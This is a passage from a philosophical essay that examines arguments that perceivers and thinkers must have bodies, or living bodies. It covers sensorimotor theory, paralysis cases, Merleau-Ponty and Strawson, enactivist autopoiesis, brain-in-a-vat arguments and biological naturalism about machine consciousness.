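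Whether or not Noë is right about the spoon, we can ask of any perceiver what makes its sensations concern one place rather than another.

### Hearing a sound on the left

A sound from the left usually reaches the left ear slightly before the right. A brain can register this delay, but registering a delay is not yet hearing something on the left. The same signal might have stood for something else, such as the pitch of the sound. The philosopher Gareth Evans's answer, which Clark quotes, is that the signal comes to stand for a direction by being linked with behaviour. Rick Grush and Pete Mandik, also philosophers, give related arguments. In outline, the argument runs:

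1. To hear a sound as on the left is to hear it as lying in a certain direction from oneself.
2. Nothing in the signal alone makes it stand for that direction.
3. It stands for that direction because it disposes the hearer to act in ways that suit the direction, such as turning, pointing or walking towards the sound.
4. So only something with such dispositions can hear a sound as on the left.

Mandik supports the third step by saying that we cannot imagine hearing a sound from a particular direction without knowing how to orient ourselves towards it. Grush makes a similar point about time. Someone who hears a siren as pulsating can nod or tap a finger along with it, and Grush doubts that a creature that couldn't do anything like this would hear the pulse. Clark asks us to imagine creatures who see the world upside down but who climb, reach and plan their climbs without ever making a mistake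 or being surprised. It is hard to say what "upside down" could mean here.

The third step is plausible for directions from oneself, even against the objection that other links would do as well as links to action. A hearer who cannot turn can perhaps still judge that the sound is on the same side as the window, but this leaves open what makes the window seem to be on the left. If nothing the hearer could do depended on the difference, we could swap "left" and "right" throughout its judgments and they would fit together just as well. The step is less plausible for space in general, since a person can know from a map that a church is north of a river without any idea of how to turn towards either.

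It is also unclear how much of a body the argument requires. A system with a row of fixed microphones can pick out sound from the left by changing how it combines their signals, without moving any part. If this counts as orienting towards a sound, a perceiver of direction needs a location and some way of selecting among directions, but not a body part that turns. Otherwise, a defender of the argument has to explain what turning a head adds.

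### Cause or part?

Ned Block's complaint that 4E authors mistake causes for parts applies directly to sensorimotor theory. In a passage quoted in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (Thompson and Cosmelli 2012), he holds that the smallest condition metaphysically sufficient for a given perceptual experience includes nothing outside the brain. Moving around normally causes the relevant brain state, but the experience would still occur if that state came about in some other way. In his example, particles come together by chance to form a brain in that state, with no body. Its experience would feel the same as the original but would not represent the same things.

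Thompson and Cosmelli answer that Block has mistaken an explanatory proposal for a metaphysical one. On the enactive view, perceiving is interacting with the world, so an account of perception that mentions only the brain leaves out part of what it is meant to explain.

Both sides may be right, because one is talking about perception and the other about experience. Block's chance brain has nothing around it to see or hear, so most people would say that it perceives nothing, however vivid its experience. Perception may therefore require interaction with a world even if experience does not. But this reply supports only the claim about perception, not the claim about consciousness.

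The evidence from the goggles also cannot settle what experience consists in. The philosopher Susan Hurley, whose 1998 book *Consciousness in Action* helped inspire sensorimotor theory, argued that perception depends on loops running from movement to sensation and back. But she warned against reading the features of such mechanisms into the mental states they make possible. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* explains that the loops alone therefore do not establish that perceiving and acting are essentially connected.

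Clark largely agrees with Block about sensorimotor theory as a general account of perception. Brains like ours may record that a line is straight by recording how its image changes as the eye moves. That would be a fact about how our brains store the information, and another brain might store it differently. To test for a stronger connection, Clark asks whether we can imagine the experience staying the same while the relevant bodily details, or the perceiver's potential for action, differ. He thinks we cannot do this for direction and orientation, so he finds the argument persuasive for spatial content but is not convinced that it extends to all perception.

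He suggests a way to extend the theory to colour and other qualities. We could drop the requirement that the skills involve movement and include recognising, sorting and matching, as the philosopher Philip Pettit does for colour. This may well make the theory more plausible, but it also makes it less useful to anyone who thinks that perceivers need bodies, because sorting shades of red does not obviously require muscles.

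*Behaviorism Revisited*, by Block, raises a different objection. Consider someone who can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark and is so paralysed that she can only blink. So few sensorimotor contingencies remain that we could program them all into a laptop. If experience consisted in those contingencies, the laptop would have experiences like hers, which Block finds absurd. O'Regan and Noë could reply that visual awareness also requires using one's sensorimotor skills in thought and planning, which the laptop does not do. They say this requirement applies to a creature "or a machine for that matter".

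The laptop example shows at most that sensorimotor skill is not enough for experience. Someone who cannot move but still perceives is a more relevant case for deciding whether it is necessary.

### The paralysed perceiver

*Is perceiving bodily action?* (Aizawa, 2019) argues that research on paralysis strongly challenges the claim that perceiving is bodily action. If seeing consisted in moving, anyone who stopped moving altogether would stop seeing. But Block notes that people who have been completely paralysed for a short time often report that their experience was normal.

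Noë says that perceiving requires practical knowledge of what movement would do, not actual movement, although he sometimes writes that perceiving is a way of acting. Paralysed people still have this knowledge. They understand, without thinking about it, that looking left makes the scene slide to the right. He adds that most of them can move their eyes and head, and many lead very active lives. Clark makes the same point in terms of dispositions. A sugar lump is soluble even in a dry cupboard, and a paralysed listener may likewise be disposed to turn towards a sound even though something prevents her from turning.

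This reply deals with the paralysed perceiver, but it makes a bodiless perceiver easier to believe in. Suppose a drug has blocked the signals from a woman's nerves to her muscles. According to the reply, she is still disposed to turn her head because she would turn it if the drug wore off. But a brain in a vat would also turn its head if it were given a body, and it is hard to see why only the woman's "would" shows a disposition. If we say instead that she keeps her practical knowledge, that knowledge is presumably stored in her brain, so a brain in a vat could have it too.

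A defender could require that a perceiver have a body, even if that body doesn't work. That seems arbitrary, because a patient whose nerves have permanently wasted away is no closer to being able to turn her head than one who would need a new neck.

Alternatively, the defender could require that the perceiver learned the skill by moving, as the walking kitten did. Perception would then depend on the perceiver's past, but an exact duplicate who had just come into existence would have no past. Such a duplicate of a paralysed listener would have everything inside her that the listener has, yet under this requirement she would hear no sound as coming from the left.

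The neurologist Antonio Damasio, whom Thompson and Cosmelli quote, suggests another answer. If scientists fed a brain in a vat realistic bodily signals, they would have built a substitute body, and so would have confirmed that a normal mind needs one. This is partly right, but a source of signals is a body only in a very thin sense, and if it counts as one, the claim that a normal mind needs a body excludes little. Damasio also doubts that the substitute could match the signals a real body sends. Shapiro asks in reply why the brain would lack a normal mind if the signals were exactly the same.

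### Asking what makes experience possible

Hurley's further argument is transcendental. Transcendental arguments, associated above all with Kant, start from a feature of experience that hardly anyone would deny and work back to what must be true for it to be possible. This is roughly Charles Taylor's definition, which *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* quotes. Such arguments do not rely on surveys of actual perceivers, so they are well suited to supporting claims about every possible perceiver.

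One such argument starts from the fact that a person's experiences belong together in a single point of view. When you see a red pencil, your experience of the red and your experience of the pencil are both yours. Kant suggested that this is because you can think of each of them as yours. On this reading, a unified point of view depends on something the subject can do, which is to direct its thought at one thing or another, so a conscious perceiver must be an agent.

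But directing one's thought is a mental act that a person can perform while lying perfectly still, so the conclusion that perceivers must be agents does not establish that they have bodies. Hurley keeps this conclusion but looks for a different sort of agency, partly because Kant's seems too demanding, since many animals presumably have unified experience without being able to make judgments about it. She also argues that two experiences cannot be united by a further thought that they belong together, because that thought would itself need to be united with them. She looks instead to action guided by perception, which is more plausibly bodily. But to show that perceivers need bodies, her argument would have to show that only bodily action can unify a point of view.

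### Merleau-Ponty's bodily subject

In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), Maurice Merleau-Ponty argues that the subject of experience is itself bodily. He rejects both the view that the self is a mind lodged in a body and the view that it is merely a complicated physical object. Thompson, in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, presents his position together with related ideas from Edmund Husserl. We can lay out the reasoning like this:

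1. Things appear to a perceiver from a perspective. We see one side of a wine bottle and are aware that it has others.
2. If something appears from a perspective, the subject it appears to must be spatially related to it.
3. Only something with a body can be spatially related to things.
4. We are aware of the hidden sides as sides we could bring into view by our own movement, for instance by walking round the table.
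5. We do not have to find our body among the things we perceive before we can move it. It is the "here" from which other things are near or far.
6. So the perceiving subject is not something that merely owns a body. It is a body that perceives and moves itself.

The fifth step is the most distinctive. Someone who wants a teacup just reaches for it, without working out where her hand is, where the cup is, and how to bring them together. For her, the cup is already within reach or out of it. Merleau-Ponty also describes one hand touching the other. The hand that was merely being touched can begin to feel the hand touching it, so the same body both perceives and is perceived.

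The third step of the argument needs the most support. A drawing in perspective shows a scene from a definite point, but the point has no size or weight, and nobody has to be standing there. Perhaps a perceiver could likewise have a location without a body. The fourth step, that a perceiver must be able to change its point of view, partly answers this objection, because the point of view in a drawing is fixed.

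It does not follow that what a perceiver moves is a body in the ordinary sense. The engineers at the *Titanic* change their view of the wreck by moving the vessel remotely. In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson imagined a stranger arrangement, in which a person's sight depends on three bodies. Whether he sees at all depends on whether the first has its eyes open, where he sees from depends on where the second is, and which way he looks depends on how the third turns its head. As far as seeing goes, no single body would be his. Strawson took this to show that our dependence on one body for all these things is a fact about us that might have been otherwise.

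A counterexample to the claim that perceivers must have bodies would need a perceiver with no body. The engineers also have ordinary bodies, and Strawson's perceiver depends on three. In both cases, something physical is present at the scene. The cases suggest that the argument, if it works, requires a perceiver to control something with a location. They leave open whether that thing must be flesh or could be a machine or a simulation.

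### From self-consciousness to a physical self

Strawson also gave an argument that starts from self-consciousness. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), a study of Kant, he argued that a self-conscious being must have experience of an objective world. Quassim Cassam, in *Self and World* (1997), argued that such a being must also be aware of itself as a physical object in that world. Put together and simplified, their reasoning is this:

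1. A self-conscious being can think of its experiences as its own.
2. It can do this only if it can distinguish how things seem to it from how they are. Otherwise it would have no use for the idea of an experience, as opposed to the thing experienced.
3. It can draw that distinction only if it takes some of its experiences to be of objects that exist whether or not it perceives them.
4. It can make sense of unperceived objects only if it thinks of itself as located among them. It can then explain why it no longer sees the tree, for example because it has turned its back or because a wall is in the way.
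5. It can perceive such objects as solid only if it is aware of itself as something they can obstruct.
6. So it must be aware of itself, the subject of these experiences, as a physical thing among others.

The fifth step adds what the example of the drawing lacked, a reason to think that a perceiver must be aware of itself as solid. Without this step, a being could think of itself as a moving point, like a ghost that drifts through walls, and still explain why it sees the tree from one place and not from another. Cassam argues that a being with no sense of its own solidity would not experience walls as solid either.

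This is plausible for touch, where pressing against a wall and feeling it resist are hardly separable, but less convincing for sight. The ghost could watch one billiard ball stop another and conclude that two balls cannot occupy the same place. Cassam might say that the ghost would have learned how balls move but not what solidity is. It is not obvious, though, that the ghost needs to know more to experience objects.

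### How we must think and how things are

In 1968 Barry Stroud raised an objection to transcendental arguments in general. These arguments try to show that we could not have experience unless some claim were true. Stroud replied that it would be enough for experience if we believed the claim, or if things looked to us as if it were true. To show that the claim is actually true, we would need a further principle, such as the verification principle, which says that a claim is meaningful only if we can find out whether it is true. Few philosophers now accept the verification principle.

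The objection is powerful against the argument from self-consciousness, because the steps of that argument concern what a being must think about itself to make sense of its experience. Someone who dreams of being lost in a wood makes sense of what he seems to see by taking himself to be standing among trees that block his view, although he is not standing anywhere. The same problem arises for Merleau-Ponty's argument. He discussed people who still feel an arm they have lost. If someone can experience an arm that is not there, perhaps a being could experience a whole body that is not there.

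If Stroud is right, the arguments may show that any perceiver must think of itself as having a body. That would still allow for bodiless perceivers, though they would be mistaken in thinking they had bodies.

Cassam replies that Stroud's objection is most damaging to arguments meant to prove something about the external world. Other arguments are meant to prove something about the thinker, such as that it must have a certain ability, and it is harder to object to these that the thinker need only believe it has that ability. If hearing a sound as on the left requires an ability to orient oneself, a creature that merely believes it has this ability will not hear anything as on the left.

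This seems right, and it helps Evans and Merleau-Ponty more than it helps the argument from self-consciousness, because their arguments depend on what perceivers can do. But it supports only the claim that perceivers need the ability. To show that perceivers also need a body, Evans and Merleau-Ponty still have to say what part of the ability a paralysed person keeps, and why a brain in a vat could not have that too.

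### The missing premise about thinkers

Suppose these problems have solutions. Let Wx mean "x perceives a spatial world". The arguments would then establish

□∀x(Wx → Bx)

Necessarily, whatever perceives a spatial world has a body. This covers far more than human beings. It would tell us that a machine without the right sort of body does not perceive a room, whatever it can say about rooms. But it does not give us the unrestricted claim, □∀x(Tx → Bx), unless we add that every possible thinker perceives a spatial world:

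□∀x(Tx → Wx)

Sensorimotor theory does not supply the premise that anything that thinks must perceive. Noë argues for the converse, that anything that perceives must be capable of thought. He allows that blind creatures may be able to think, but because they can still perceive by touch, this leaves open whether a thinker could lack perception altogether, and he gives no argument that it couldn't.

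The argument from self-consciousness comes closer, because it moves from a kind of thinking to experience of objects. But it applies only to self-conscious thinkers, and a dog may think without being self-conscious in the required sense. Strawson himself wondered whether the objects had to be in space. In *Individuals* he imagined a being that experienced only sounds. A continuous background tone, which he called the master-sound, rose and fell in pitch, and each pitch was a sort of place where the being could expect to find other sounds again. He was unsure how far such a being could think of the sounds as existing unheard. If it could, it would experience objects without perceiving anything as near, far or solid.

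He also allowed that a person might survive the death of his body and continue to have thoughts and memories, as long as he thought of himself as someone who once had a body. In the terms used for the senses, this requirement is past-directed, because the thinker must have had a body at some time but need not have one now.

Someone who denies that pure thinkers are possible could use the second step to argue that every thinker must perceive objects. A thinker has to be able to distinguish how things seem from how they are, and perhaps only a perceiver of objects can do that. But a mathematician does something similar when she discovers that a proof that seemed valid is not, and she doesn't have to look at anything in space to do it. If a being that had never perceived anything could do the same, it could think of itself as having been wrong without thinking of itself as being anywhere.

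## Must anything that thinks have a living body?

Many enactivists believe that only living things can think. In their view, it must matter to a thinker whether it gets things right, and things can go well or badly only for something alive. A mathematician who finds a mistake in her proof, for example, has fallen short of a standard she cares about. A pocket calculator with a faulty chip also gives wrong answers, but they are wrong by our standards, and it makes no difference to the calculator whether it adds correctly.

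O'Regan and Noë do not hold this view, although their theory is also called "enactive". *Living systems*, a critique of the life-based view, names Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo as its main proponents. It excludes Noë and Hurley, who do not give the self-producing organisation of living things a central place. A robot with the right skills might perceive on a sensorimotor theory, but on the life-based view it would also have to be a living thing, or something very like one.

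### From life to mind

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Thinking is a kind of cognition, and cognition is sense-making, in which a system treats its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation.
2. Sense-making requires norms that are the system's own.
3. A system has norms of its own only if it must keep producing itself or perish.
4. A system that must keep producing itself or perish is a living body.
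5. So anything that thinks has a living body.

*Making Sense of Sense-Making* (Thompson and Stapleton, 2008) presents most of these ideas, though it aims to explain the enactive approach rather than defend it in detail. Its example is a bacterium in water with more sugar in one direction. The bacterium tumbles until it happens to face a way that brings it more sugar, then swims forward. Sugar is food for the bacterium because of how its metabolism works. The molecules would be the same if there were no bacteria, but they would not be food.

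The bacterium is also constantly making itself. Its chemical reactions produce the molecules that carry out those reactions, along with the membrane that holds them together. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars, and other firms build and repair the factory.

Autopoiesis alone gives a cell only one standard, whether it keeps going. A cell that passively absorbed whatever sugar drifted past could meet that standard, but nothing it did would treat more sugar as better than less. Di Paolo's (2005) *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* therefore added adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself in relation to the conditions it needs to survive. The swimming bacterium is adaptive because it heads for more sugar before it starves. Adaptivity introduces degrees, so an organism can be healthy,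 tired or under stress, not just alive or dead. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the organism.

Finally, the bacterium's processes are precarious, meaning that each would run down without the others even if physical conditions stayed the same. If we take an enzyme out of the cell, it eventually breaks down and nothing replaces it. A robot's wheel motor, by contrast, will go on turning if we disconnect it from the rest of the robot and attach it to a similar battery.

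The argument does not mention hands, eyes or upright posture, and its main example has no brain. With Lx for "x has a living body", the conclusion is

□∀x(Tx → Lx)

The argument's conclusion is that anything that thinks must have a living body. Unlike most 4E arguments, it applies to every possible mind, so if it is sound, it rules out a disembodied artificial mind. Self-production is also the sort of process that the hidden-essence argument needed, because octopuses and people with locked-in syndrome have it and servers do not.

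### Starting from biology

The choice of a bacterium fits Lyon and Keijzer's complaint, in *The Human Stain*, that cognitive science has usually started with human abilities, such as language and chess, and measured everything else against them. They compare this to staining a sample under a microscope, which makes some features vivid and leaves others hard to see. The Gram stain, for instance, separates bacteria by the structure of their cell walls. It encouraged biologists to believe in a major natural division that later research has shown to be less clear.

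Lyon and Keijzer recommend starting from the principles of biology, as geneticists did when they worked on yeast and fruit flies. They report that bacteria have a form of memory, combine several cues over time and communicate with one another.

This method makes us less likely to mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement of cognition. But every organism that biologists study is alive, so we cannot use the method to learn whether being alive is itself a requirement. Lyon and Keijzer do not claim that we can. They describe their approach as a choice of starting point, not a belief about what cognition is, and say that whether engineers could build a machine with the same processes is "beside the point".

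Lyon and Keijzer observe that in bacteria, the chemical pathways that steer the cell towards food are distinct from those that break the food down, although the two are linked. They suggest treating the steering, and not the metabolism, as a minimal form of cognition. This may help a critic of the view that thinking requires a living body, since perhaps a machine could have the steering without the metabolism. An enactivist will answer that steering towards sugar is cognition only because sugar is good for the bacterium, whereas a toy car that steered towards sugar would have no use for it.

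### Does the definition do all the work?

One objection is that enactivists define cognition in a way that guarantees their conclusion. If "cognition" means the activity by which a living thing looks after itself, then it requires life by definition. But a machine that does not look after itself might still prove theorems, weigh evidence and revise its opinions, so the definition does little to settle whether machines can think.

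Enactivists can reply that they are proposing an account of what cognition is, not stipulating a meaning, and that we should judge the account by what it explains, such as what bacteria have in common with animals and why anything matters to a thinker. Their opponents also start from an account, since someone who says that cognition is information processing has already decided that computers can do it.

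It would help if cognitive scientists agreed on a mark of the cognitive, a set of conditions that all cognition meets and nothing else does. In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin argues that nobody can supply one at present. Cognitive science consists of rival research traditions whose suggested marks contradict one another. For example, some traditions hold that cognition requires representations, while others deny it. Experiments do not settle the matter because the traditions disagree about which findings are relevant.

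Stipulating a definition would not help either. As Facchin notes, we are free to define a feline as a piece of furniture that weighs less than three kilograms and dates from before 1947, but we would learn nothing about cats by doing so.

Even researchers within one tradition disagree about which systems have cognition. Facchin describes two groups who both think of cognition as a process by which a system brings about the sensations that its survival requires. One group concludes that all living things have cognition, while the other reserves it for systems that can make fairly sophisticated inferences about what would happen if things were different.

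If Facchin is right, critics cannot refute enactivists by citing the correct definition of cognition. But it is enactivists who claim that nothing without a living body could think, and they need more than a definition that rival traditions reject to establish it.

Whatever "cognition" means, a mathematician who judges that there are infinitely many primes is thinking, and she does not seem to be treating anything as good or bad for her survival. Thompson and Stapleton accept that people solve abstract problems, but hold that this narrow kind of cognition presupposes a broader, emotional kind. They cite evidence that brain regions once considered emotional also take part in cognition, and that regions once considered cognitive also take part in emotion. This is good evidence about creatures with brains like ours, but it does not show that every possible abstract thinker must have emotions.

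### Whose norms?

It is easier to accept that a thinker needs norms of its own than to show that such norms can come only from having to stay alive. A person who judges that it is raining is trying to get something right, whereas a broken rain gauge is not trying to do anything.

Natural selection is one alternative source of norms. A heart is supposed to pump blood even when it fails to, and the philosopher Ruth Millikan explains this by pointing out that hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Learning might also supply norms. If engineers reward a program for winning at chess, it learns to choose winning moves, and we can say it has made a mistake when it loses its queen for nothing. Or a designer might give a machine a goal, as we give a thermostat a temperature to maintain.

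Enactivists reply that norms like these belong to someone else, or to no one. Nothing goes wrong for the thermostat when the room is cold. If the engineers reversed the reward, the chess program would learn to lose just as readily and be no worse off. We cannot reverse a bacterium's standards, because a bacterium that swam away from sugar would starve. A history of selection does not make norms a system's own either, since it concerns only the past. An exact duplicate of a bacterium, formed a moment ago and without ancestors, would still starve without food.

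This seems right about thermostats, but it does not follow that a norm must come from self-production to be one's own. A child who learns honesty from her parents may come to value it as much as she values anything. The norm is then her own, even though her parents supplied it and she would have valued something else if they had raised her differently.

Staying alive is also a poor explanation of many norms that animals and people follow. Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and then die. A hunger striker refuses food that her body needs. A belief that one is healthy might lengthen one's life and still be false.

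Enactivists have an answer to this in a passage by Di Paolo that Thompson and Stapleton quote. He says that the identity a system tries to conserve need not be that of a living organism, and may instead be a self that exists through language and social life, or an organised bundle of habits. On this view, the hunger striker starves her body to remain the person who made a promise.

Tracing norms to habits and social selves is more believable as an account of people, but it makes it harder to conclude that anything that thinks must have a living body. In human beings, habits and social selves depend on a living body. But suppose an artificial system had habits that would each fade unless the others kept it going, and that it acted to preserve them. These habits would be precarious and depend on one another, the same features that were supposed to make the bacterium's norms its own. An enactivist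 could accept that this system has norms without being alive, but would then have to give up the third step. Keeping that step would require a further argument that habits supply norms only when they belong to a living thing.

### Enough for a mind, or necessary for one?

Thompson and Stapleton say that autopoiesis and adaptivity are "jointly sufficient for sense-making". A bacterium, for example, produces and regulates itself, and it treats sugar as good. But a sufficient condition need not be a necessary one. Burning something produces light, and for most of history people had to burn something to have light at night, but an electric lamp produces light without burning anything.

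An enactivist may reply that sense-making and autonomy are inseparable. Thompson and Stapleton call sense-making "the interactional and relational side of autonomy", and if the two are sides of one thing, nothing could have one without the other. But this follows from their account of sense-making, and a critic can again ask why all thinking should fit that account.

Thompson and Stapleton say that cognition requires "not autopoiesis but adaptive autonomy", and that nothing in principle rules out ways of achieving autonomy besides autopoiesis. A system is autonomous in their sense if its processes depend on one another, hold together as a unit and determine how the system can interact with the world. They think that immune systems and insect colonies may qualify, although neither builds a boundary around itself as a cell does. An ant colony is made up of living bodies, but it is not obviously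 a living body itself.

The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong for their own view. They can conclude only that whatever thinks must be autonomous, adaptive and precarious. Whether a computer program could be all of these depends partly on how we describe autonomy. Described abstractly, autonomy is a pattern of mutual dependence, and a computer simulation of a cell might have that pattern. But Thompson and Stapleton also require a physically realised system to take in energy and matter and use them to sustain itself. A simulated cell does not do this, and the computer keeps running as before even if the cell's simulated membrane bursts.

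The enactivist claim that a thinker must have a body that rebuilds itself is more plausible as a consequence of the laws of nature than as a metaphysical necessity. Suppose a mathematician became indestructible halfway through a proof, so that her body no longer had to rebuild itself. It is hard to believe that she would stop thinking at that moment and finish the proof by some other means. An enactivist can answer that the laws of nature rule out such a body, because everything that acts uses energy and wears out. That is probably true, but servers also wear out, and technicians replace their parts. The enactivist still has to explain why a thinker must do its own repairs.

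### What a vat would have to supply

Thompson also developed an argument about consciousness with the neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli, and it starts from the brain. Philosophers often imagine a living brain in a vat, connected to a computer that sends it the signals a body normally would. If its experience would be just like ours, the rest of the body seems inessential to consciousness. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) follow Daniel Dennett's advice to work out the details of such stories, and ask what the vat would have to do.

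The vat would first have to keep the brain alive. The brain would need to float in a fluid that carried away waste, and it would need a supply of blood or something similar. That supply would have to vary across the brain, following the activity of its cells. When the brain needs more glucose, it can cause the adrenal glands to release hormones that raise the level in the blood. The vat would therefore need substitutes for the heart, lungs and glands that responded continuously to what the brain was doing.

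To supply the appearance of a world, the vat would also have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's own commands to move the eyes, without upsetting the blood supply. Dennett argues that even the fastest computer could not calculate the signals in time, and that there are too many possibilities to store them in advance. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best solution, and probably the only one, is to let the brain control real sense organs and means of movement, which could be synthetic.

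In outline, their reasoning is this:

1. The brain generates much of its own activity, and its needs change with that activity from moment to moment.
2. So whatever keeps it alive must respond to the brain and be partly under its control.
3. Experience like ours also requires sensory input that changes in the right way when the brain issues commands.
4. In practice, only real sensory and motor systems could provide this.
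5. A system that sustains itself and controls its own dealings with the world is a body.
6. So any vat that did the job would be a substitute body.

Thompson and Cosmelli call this conclusion a null hypothesis, meaning that we should accept it until someone shows otherwise. They answer Shapiro's question about a brain in a vat whose inputs are exactly normal by saying that the brain is so sensitive to small differences that the same inputs could lead two brains into different states. They add that nobody could work out the right inputs beforehand, since most of them result from the brain's own activity.

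The argument implies that the vat would have to be much less like a jar, but its conclusion is limited. Thompson and Cosmelli allow that the state of a person's brain might entirely fix her experience. They claim that brain and body are so entangled that scientists cannot explain consciousness by studying neurons alone. In their earlier paper, they go further and suggest that if the relevant brain processes could not occur without a body, we would have reason to count the body as part of what constitutes consciousness. This reason may be weak, because a process can require another that only causes it.

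Thompson and Cosmelli say they are looking for the biological requirements of consciousness. A brain needs glucose, and the state of the blood affects how it works. A computer chip needs electricity and cooling, but engineers design it to give the same results whichever power station supplies the current. We can therefore separate the chip from its means of support, which Thompson and Cosmelli say we cannot do with the brain. To conclude that the chip could not be conscious, we would have to assume that consciousness requires this inseparability, and the story of the vat gives us no reason to assume it. They also say that the substitute body need not be made of the same materials as ours, as long as its organisation is similar enough, so their argument does not rule out an artificial body.

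They do hold the wider view that consciousness is a process by which an organism regulates its life. They say a brain without a body would not have experiences, even if it went through the same internal states, just as a stomach without a body would not digest. But in the eighteenth century the Italian scientist Lazzaro Spallanzani used gastric juice to digest meat in glass tubes. Digestion needs food and the right chemicals, and a body is only the usual way of bringing them together. Consciousness may still need a body, but the comparison does not show that it does.

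### Clark's case for the head

Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, argues that the machinery of human consciousness is probably all in the brain and central nervous system. This is consistent with his view that Otto's notebook is part of Otto's mind, because that case concerned stored beliefs and not conscious experience.

He does not rely on the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. A vat that does everything the body normally does cannot show that the body is irrelevant. Similarly, suppose someone loses the part of the brain that detects motion, and a vat takes over its work. The patient sees motion again, but this does not show that the missing part has no role in how the rest of us see motion.

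Clark thinks the most promising argument for including the body is that some experiences may require brain activity to unfold in a way that only a body can bring about. However, the body might still be only a cause of that activity, like a transmitter whose signal drives the picture on a television from moment to moment.

Clark uses timing to decide which role the body has. According to some theories, consciousness requires separate groups of neurons to fire within thousandths of a second of each other. The rest of the body is too slow for this because it passes on slow changes and loses fast ones, as a wall lets bass through but muffles treble. If those theories are correct, the body can influence the activity that produces experience but cannot take part in it.

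Thompson and Cosmelli reply that light crosses the eye in a fraction of the time the brain takes to build up a response, so the body is not always slower than the brain. They also insist, against both Clark and Block, that perceiving is a relation to the world. Di Paolo thinks the same is true of cognition. In a passage that Thompson and Stapleton quote, he compares it to being a twin, which nobody could discover by examining one baby.

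Their most persuasive reply is that Clark explains only the changing contents of consciousness, such as seeing a face and then a house. Being conscious at all is a background condition that changes much more slowly, and slow bodily processes, such as the release of hormones, might be part of what produces it. Hanna (2011) similarly suggests in *Minding the Body* that besides the fast, self-aware consciousness that occurs in the brain, there is a slower, unreflective kind that extends through the whole living body. These replies show that Clark's argument doesn't rule out a role for the body in consciousness, but someone still has to show that the body does more than keep the brain in working order.

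Neither result would show what every mind needs. Clark limits his conclusion to "standard human agents circa 2009" and allows that fast connections between brains and machines might change it. If he is right, human consciousness depends on a brain, which is living tissue like the rest of the body, so his argument does not directly support the idea that a nonliving thing could be conscious.

### "Cannot", "will have to" and "may need"

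Some writers state outright that minds, or conscious minds, must have living bodies. They differ on how strong this requirement is and which minds it applies to.

Hanna uses the strongest wording. According to the essential embodiment thesis, which he developed with the philosopher Michelle Maiese, conscious minds like ours are necessarily alive and "cannot be dead, disembodied, or purely mechanical". He adds that they involve all the body's vital systems, including the heart, hormones and immune system. But the thesis covers only minds like ours, so it is a version of the humanlike-mind claim. Hanna accepts that a conscious brain in a vat seems conceivable and logically possible, and says only that its consciousness would not be like ours.

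Hanna's reasons for this view are that consciousness ends if a vital organ fails and nothing replaces it, and that a thyroid disorder or a rush of adrenaline can change what experience is like. These facts would also hold if the organs only caused consciousness. Hanna also says that what matters about an organ is what it can do, not what it is made of, so an artificial heart is acceptable. It is then unclear why a machine whose parts could do everything our organs do would count as "purely mechanical". Perhaps he would say that such a machine was alive.

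Stapleton's wording about artificial systems varies. She says that systems that are "cognitive in the way that we are" will "have to be internally embodied", which is another claim about humanlike minds. But she also says that "genuinely cognitive" systems will have to include parts of the "gooey" realm, meaning bodily processes that cognitive scientists usually dismiss as mere implementation. That claim covers every artificial mind, whether or not it resembles ours.

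Her evidence concerns interoception, the sense of the body's internal condition. She describes a model by Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar in which information about the internal body shapes perception from its earliest stages and helps make a drink taste delicious or a person seem nice. She thinks interoception may be the source of our basic sense that some things are worth pursuing. For machines, she concludes only that "we may need to implement some kind of functionally equivalent" internal body. "May" fits the evidence better than "will have to", because the evidence comes from animals and leaves open whether something else could supply a sense of value.

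If a mind needs only the functional equivalent of a living body, how much this requirement excludes depends on how detailed the equivalence must be. Requiring only the internal variables that Kadambi and colleagues propose would exclude very little, since a program on a server could have them. Stapleton would probably require more, because she argues that in evolved creatures we cannot cleanly separate the procedure the mind follows from the physiology that carries it out.

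In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this view biological naturalism, a name that comes from the philosopher John Searle. Seth argues that what a brain does, unlike what a computer does, is closely tied to what it is made of, and that the brain's predictions about the world ultimately serve to keep the body alive. His claim is only about consciousness, so it allows a machine that is not alive to be highly intelligent.

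The claim that life is necessary for consciousness applies to anything conscious, but Seth does not present it as proven. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on AI's present course, and more plausible if AI systems become more like brains or living things. If life is necessary, a machine that is not alive has no chance of being conscious, so "unlikely" presumably reflects his uncertainty about whether it is. His caution seems appropriate, because both of his main reasons come from studying living creatures.

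### An artificial living thing

An engineer could satisfy most of these requirements by building a living thing. In *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009), Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke set two conditions for an artificial agent that makes sense of its world. The agent must generate and maintain its own identity as a system, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to what it needs to continue existing.

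These conditions exclude most robots as well as most programs. Designers usually choose a robot's goals, and its parts stay together whether or not it achieves them. Having to find a charger gives a robot something like a need, but if its battery runs down, someone can recharge the same robot next week.

Language models also fail conditions of this kind. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied them in 2024 and concluded that a language model is not an autonomous agent, partly because it produces neither itself nor its own goals.

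The conditions do not mention carbon or natural evolution. An artificial cell would seem to meet them if it built its own membrane, moved towards its fuel and fell apart when its chemistry stopped. An enactivist could then say that the cell had at least the beginnings of a mind, even if it did nothing else, and deny this of a program that had proved a new theorem. A critic can agree that only the cell has anything at stake and still ask why proving a theorem should require having something at stake.

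## Does the conceivability of a mind without a body show that one is possible?

A claim about every possible mind is false if there is a single possible exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the usual definition, on which a claim is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one possible world. With ◇ for "possibly", the unrestricted claim, □∀x(Tx → Bx), is therefore false if

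◇∃x(Tx ∧ ¬Bx)

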